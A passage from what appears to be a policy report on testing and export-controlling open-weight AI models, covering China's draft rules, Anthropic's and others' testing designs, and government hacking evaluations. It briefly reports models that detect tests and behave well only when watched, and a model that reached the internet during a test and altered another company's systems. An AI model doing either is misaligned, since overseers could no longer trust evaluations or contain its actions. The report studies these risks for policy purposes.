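The ministry emphasises misuse most. Its spokesperson warned that if non-state or malicious actors obtained AI that writes attack code, they could use it against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. The spokesperson also said the controls should keep AI under human control. The choice to control hacking technologies supports this explanation, although the automatic licences weaken it.

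### What Western labs could change

Western labs have a much better chance of influencing the Chinese government's concern about misuse than its wish to protect Chinese industry or its bargaining with Washington. If a lab shows that a model can break into well-defended systems, Chinese officials learn what their own companies' models may be able to do in six months. Those officials have as much reason as anyone to protect banks and power grids.

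The timing makes it possible that Mythos had some influence on the draft. Anthropic announced the model in April, and Yuyuan Tantian reported that officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of the year. Mythos became famous for finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and two of the draft's entries closely resemble these abilities. In July Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026) that China might make "the same calculation as the US" and judge open models of this kind too dangerous to release.

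But Witzke is an American analyst making a prediction. Mythos does not appear in the ministry's explanation of the draft, in Yuyuan Tantian's, or in Cheung and Wang's survey of Chinese writing on tiered control. Several Chinese legal scholars argued for tiers in 2024 and 2025, before Mythos existed, so the idea of treating the most capable open models differently did not come from Anthropic. Mythos may have added urgency to the entries on hacking, but Chinese officials have not said so.

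Yuyuan Tantian cites Anthropic in its post as an example of what China should avoid. The account describes Dario Amodei's proposal for democracies to control the AI supply chain and isolate their opponents, and contrasts it with rules that apply the same technical tests to everyone. It also rejects the idea that AI is safe only when a few control it. It argues that testing a model costs far less than training one and that open weights let researchers everywhere run the tests. Both points have some merit, but if the Chinese government believes testing is cheap, it could have required a safety test in the October notice.

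Restrictions by Western labs can also make open release more attractive to Beijing. Webster observed that Chinese companies appear to share their best models with everyone while American companies keep even their older ones closed, which earns China goodwill and customers. When Anthropic limits a model to selected, mostly American organisations, a Chinese lab with a similar model can win over those left out. Anthropic's restriction may therefore alert Chinese officials to the risks of such a model and also give them a reason to accept those risks.

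Chinese companies have had much clearer influence on the draft. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the industry had warned regulators in July about tighter controls. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had changed some AI entries since an earlier version and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The lawyers did not say whether the adopted suggestions included automatic licences for open releases.

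### The September summit

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover Chinese companies that are outside American jurisdiction, because Beijing would enforce it. Trump and Xi met in the United States in late September, and Hall, writing that week, expected them to discuss AI safety.

Any understanding they reached had no visible effect on the export rules that followed three weeks later. The October notice cites only Chinese trade law, and the ministry's explanation does not mention the meeting. The explanation offers other countries dialogue, on the basis of mutual respect and equality, about AI spreading or escaping control, but this general invitation commits neither side to testing or withholding a model. The summit can't have prompted the draft, because officials were working on it months earlier, but the meeting could have affected when they published it.

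### Whether a crackdown is coming

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people have predicted that Chinese companies would stop publishing open weights, but the companies have continued. Webster therefore advised against interpreting Beijing's statements as signs of either a crackdown or unconditional support. He thinks the government wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them. It evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

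Other analysts expect China to move towards tighter control. The Wire China argued that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approached the frontier, and warned that without reliable tests, officials might misjudge which models to restrict and let a dangerous one spread everywhere. Cheung and Wang thought a tiered system was the likely outcome. After the draft came out, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the supply of models but was making clear that it could.

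The draft keeps open releases easy, which fits Webster's account, but it also creates the legal means to stop them. Officials could end automatic licensing for one class of model, or interpret the ban on malicious-code technology broadly, without building a new system.

Webster's evidence is also dated. He wrote in August, when British and American evaluators had just found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier at hacking. By September, GLM-5.3 had nearly closed that gap, and its developer still released the weights. This suggests that Beijing will tolerate more risk than was assumed by those who expected it to respond to Mythos-like models, or that it had not yet worked out how to assess the risk. A serious attack on a Chinese bank or hospital using a Chinese open model would probably test that tolerance sooner than anything a Western lab does.

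## Proposals to test open and closed models alike

China's draft export rules don't require a company to test a model before publishing its weights, and the White House's review doesn't cover open models. Several proposals would require or encourage tests for both open and closed models. They differ on which models to include, who should test them and what should happen when a model fails.

### Compulsory tests for the largest developers

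In July 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. His company, Anthropic, had published a design for such testing in June. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

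These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months. Each would also have to bring in an independent evaluator to read its unredacted reports, use its most capable models, and publish a review.

Anthropic was less certain about how a government should stop an unsafe model, so it listed options. An agency could act if a company skipped a required report, chose a biased or unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the company's safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the company from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent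 abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first and bar it from relying on its own view of the risk.

Most of the duties come from Anthropic's existing practice, including the safety framework and the regular risk reports. The power to block a model would be new, and Congress would have to create it.

The design suits closed models better than open ones. As with the Massachusetts proposal, a company could publish weights between two outside reviews, and an order to restrict a model already in use would not affect copies already downloaded. In his July statement, Amodei asked for tests before release, which would solve this problem if the law made companies wait for the results.

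The revenue test could also exempt Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Zhipu's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). At that rate, it would not pass $500 million until 2028, and the rules would not apply to Zhipu before then unless it spent over $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic acknowledges that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense than a compute threshold. For open weights, lawmakers would do better to start with a capability threshold and exempt small companies only when their models are weak.

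In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposed that the government test the most capable open models and ban those that fail. His example was Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a hacking test, an outside tester's mistake let the model onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no reason why that should exempt it from testing.

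### Opening a model in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose using test results to decide how open a model should be. Most models would remain fully open. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let only approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data. Other people could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

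If no tier was safe enough, the developer would not release the model. Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without access to the strongest models.

Government bodies such as AISI would set the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields like chemical weapons. Developers would have to show that a model met those thresholds. AISI already promotes a suitable format for this, the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step.

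The tiers resemble OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and Thinking Machines' more recent plan. The main addition is that someone other than the developer would set the conditions. AISI could publish thresholds without new powers, but developers could ignore them until a legislature made them binding.

Approved downloads are the weakest part of the plan, because one researcher can leak the weights to everyone. That happened to Stable Diffusion 12 days into its staged release. A sandbox is safer but less useful to researchers who need to alter the model.

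### Matching scrutiny to the closed frontier

In a voluntary framework from November 2026, Tse and colleagues vary the amount of testing with a model's distance from the best closed models:

- A model that exceeds the closed frontier gets the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- A model that matches the frontier gets standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
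- A model well below the frontier gets a simplified evaluation, and the industry otherwise governs itself.

The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone according to the risk that remains. It can publish the weights of a green model, but a yellow model needs a staged or restricted release. If the model is red, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

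The limits are stricter for open models than for closed ones. A developer has to consider what a well-equipped team could make the model do by fine-tuning it, since that team could then share the altered version with people who lack the skill to make one. The framework also accounts for how well a society could withstand the harm. This is hard to apply to open weights, because people in every country can download them, including those with weak defences.

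The outside audit would rarely happen, because open models have recently trailed closed ones by several months and very few would exceed the frontier. The framework would be much stronger if it required an audit for any model that matches the frontier.

Tse and colleagues draw heavily on lab practice. They recommend tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, from the leading Chinese developer Zhipu. On 14 August, Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It let selected security partners test the model first, then widened access, and then published the weights. Zhipu delayed the weights explicitly for safety, but nobody could have made it wait longer.

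### A safe harbour in return for open releases

American labs want to cooperate against theft and other security threats, but competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, so companies can't be sure of the outcome. Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that the outcome may be less certain for cooperation on unreleased models than on public ones. The labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a promise that certain kinds of cooperation will not expose them to penalties.

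In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed offering labs a protection in exchange for open weights. To claim it, a lab would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The conservative think tank mainly wants to give developers a dependable American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, so its plan would produce more open releases.

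Congress would have to create the exemption, but it would not need to give anyone the power to ban a model. A lab that wanted to keep its weights secret might prefer to fail the safety test, since it would still get the legal protection. Evaluators would therefore need to watch for companies that exaggerate a danger, as well as the more usual problem of companies that hide one.

The safe harbour would not affect a Chinese developer, or an American one that had no use for the protection.

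| Design | Trigger | Tester | If a model fails | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High compute, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Developer, then an independent evaluator | Possible fines or a ban on further models | Exempt if below the compute threshold |
| Özcan and colleagues | Crossing a safety threshold | Developer, using government institutes' methods | Restricted access or no release | Fully open |
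| Tse and colleagues | Distance from the closed frontier | Developer, plus an auditor if above the frontier | Staged, restricted or suspended release | Simplified tests |
| Manhattan Institute | A lab claims antitrust protection | Independent evaluator | Weights stay closed | No duty unless the lab claims protection |

### One model under two designs

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that matches the best closed models in hacking but is a year behind them in biology. The model scores 57% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview got the same score in CAISI's tests.

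Under Anthropic's design, whether the rules apply depends on the company's size. If it earns $200 million a year and spends $300 million on research, it is exempt and can publish the weights immediately. A much larger company would have to test the model. The biology result would probably be acceptable, but an evaluator could find a catastrophic risk from hacking, because anyone could remove the model's refusals. The agency could act on that finding alone, even if the other results were good.

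The larger company might pass if it kept the same model closed, because Anthropic's test is based on a model's risk as deployed, with its safeguards working. Filters and account bans could reduce a hosted service's risk to an acceptable level.

Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, the company's size makes no difference. The model matches the frontier in hacking, so it gets the standardised tests, and the company should try to make it more dangerous by fine-tuning it. Biology needs only a light check. If the hacking risk is serious but below the red line, the model is rated yellow. The company could then give it to security firms first, offer it as a hosted service next, and publish the weights once defenders have fixed the flaws it found. If the risk crosses the red line, the company should suspend the release.

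The small company therefore faces no restriction under Anthropic's design but a delay under the voluntary framework. For the large company, Anthropic's design is tougher because the government could enforce it.

### Where controls still work after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. The weights themselves are a poor target. A January 2025 US export rule exempted open weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration dropped that rule. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, opposed export controls on open weights in August 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

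Computing power is easier to control than released models. By mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department had issued a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing. *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, a CSIS discussion with Kurland (2026), covers the rule. Such a rule can slow the training of the next open model, but it cannot remove copies of current models that people have already downloaded.

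Cloud companies could also help enforce the tests, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. A government could order Amazon, Google and Microsoft not to run a model that had failed. A customer renting the companies' machines privately might still disguise the model, and a criminal group with enough money could buy its own hardware. Smaller models would escape this control almost entirely.

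Hosting platforms are the easiest place to stop casual downloads. Tse and colleagues see them as one of the main remaining places to check users' identities and monitor use. Hugging Face, an American company, would have to obey an American ban, but ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China, would not. Platforms would also have to identify altered copies, since people often upload modified models without the original restrictions.

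Government agencies could also refuse to buy any product that relies on an untested model. This would not stop an attacker, but companies that sell to the government would have a reason to ask for test results.

American courts might limit some of these measures. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as beyond its legal authority, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Vagle (2026) wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects weights as speech, but he advised lawmakers to include speech protections in any licensing system. Courts usually expect clear standards and prompt judicial review when a government licenses speech, and Anthropic's design already includes such review.

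### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI can download an open model and test it without anyone's permission. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days later.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of CAISI's ten technical tasks that involved building attacks and whose malicious purpose was less obvious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. However, no publicly known attack hijacked it, which matters to businesses that let a model read their email.

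CAISI left GLM-5.2's own refusals in place, so an attacker who removed them could get more help than these tests suggest. The biology test measured only how readily the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so it cannot show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

These tests help buyers and defenders, but they come too late to affect the release. Kimi K3, however, was assessed before its weights were due. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

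The hosted service allowed only some of the usual tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not reach the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models reached that stage in an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

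A developer that offers a hosted service before publishing the weights therefore lets foreign governments test the model first, even without a formal agreement. In this case they had 11 days. They could have warned defenders about a bad result, but could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing.

### Whether only the law-abiding would obey

Critics of a ban say it would stop honest companies from using a dangerous model while criminals downloaded it anyway. Amodei made a similar point when he opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models.

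MacCarthy replies that governments don't abandon laws against guns or child sexual abuse material because some people break them. A ban would push dangerous models onto obscure sites, where fewer people would find them. The comparison with guns is weak because copying a file costs almost nothing. The comparison with child sexual abuse material is better because it also spreads as files, and it suggests that a ban would reduce casual misuse but not stop a determined group.

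A rule that applies before publication avoids much of the problem, because the developer, not the criminal, has to obey it. Most developers of frontier models are well-known companies with offices, investors and customers. If a company never publishes the weights, criminals have to steal them or train their own model.

*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, makes a stronger objection, that restricting one model does not contain its capability. It reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, used several older open models in parallel to get results comparable to Mythos Preview's on the same software. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported that a similar system matched Mythos and Fable.

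This evidence is less convincing for building attacks than for finding flaws. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out months after Mythos Preview and still scored far below it on ExploitBench. But the benchmark tested each model alone, so it may underestimate what an attacker could do using several together. A good pre-release test should therefore include combinations of models, which OpenAI did not try with gpt-oss.

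### Whether testing would help China

R Street also argues that restrictions drive users to Chinese models. When the Commerce Department's order made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, developers abroad learned that Washington could suddenly take away an American model. Just Security warns that shutting down American work on open weights would probably not slow China and would lead more of the world to adopt Chinese models.

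This is a good argument against a ban on open weights, but a test would do much less harm. On 3 December, the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability. A 30-day test that applied only to American companies could increase the gap to about 114 days. That is a disadvantage, but developers could shorten the delay by starting the test before the model was finished, and weaker models would be exempt.

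The United States could also apply the test to every model on its market. MacCarthy thinks this would give the country more influence in talks with China, because Chinese developers would have to pass the test to keep their American customers. This would put more pressure on companies that sell hosted services in America than on a company that earns its money in China and gives its weights away.

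An essay in Lawfare rejects the idea that any American restriction gives China the advantage. The conduct of Chinese companies since August gives this view some support. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights, and DeepSeek adopted its own conditions for release, although no American law required either. But a voluntary delay of two weeks is much easier for a company to accept than a foreign government's power to block its model.

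### How long a test result lasts

As with gpt-oss, better tools and fine-tuning methods could make a model more dangerous after it has passed its test, so the developer has to allow a margin of safety before publishing the weights.

Suppose a model scores 70 on a scale where 100 is unacceptable, and better tools raise its score by 5% a month. It would pass 100 in the eighth month. To stay below 100 for two years, it would have to score no more than 31 at release. Requiring a margin that large would rule out many useful models. Defenders also improve during those two years, so the unacceptable level might rise, but nobody can promise that it will rise fast enough.

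Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever the developer materially changes its training, its tools or how it is released. They also want developers to check periodically whether many small increases have added up to a large one. Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. These steps would help with the next model but not with weights that are already public.

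Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which Tse and colleagues see as a growing problem. A model could pass by behaving well only during the test. This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of skill, since pretending to be harmless is easier than producing a working attack by accident.

### Paying for safer American models

Governments could also pay developers to make safer open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), published in September, proposed that the US government promise a fixed sum to any American lab that delivers an open-weight model meeting set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin thought the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. The government would pay only for a finished model and would take no stake in the company.

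Hedlin also wants federal agencies that need customised models to prefer secure American open ones. This would extend the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which already promotes such models. He suggests that closed labs sell smaller American developers the right to distil their models.

He gives several reasons to expect safety benefits. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and many of the leading safety researchers, so it is well placed to develop safeguards that survive fine-tuning. It could share those methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. China might also take an American proposal on open weights more seriously if the rules restricted strong American models too.

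A lab would get the payment only if its model met the safety standard, which would give the standard some force without a new power to ban anything. Ordinary businesses might switch to the safer models if these were as good and cheap as the alternatives. Attackers could keep using whichever model had the weakest safeguards, so the programme would reduce misuse only if other developers copied its methods.

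A prize for performance could also increase the risk by encouraging labs to publish stronger weights sooner. Selling distillation rights would help open models catch up with closed ones. Both would leave defenders less time to prepare. The government could reduce this danger by setting a firm limit on models' hacking and biology skills and rewarding performance only in other areas, though hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill.

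### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closest to an international promise of testing. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so each company can decide when a test is appropriate and what to do with the result. The alerts could be more useful for open weights. If a closed lab finds a dangerous skill in its new model, a quick warning could give other governments several months to prepare for an open model with the same skill.

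Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, although their companies make nearly all of the strongest open-weight models. Google and Meta did not sign either. Meta had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, and by the time of the Paris Call it had announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.
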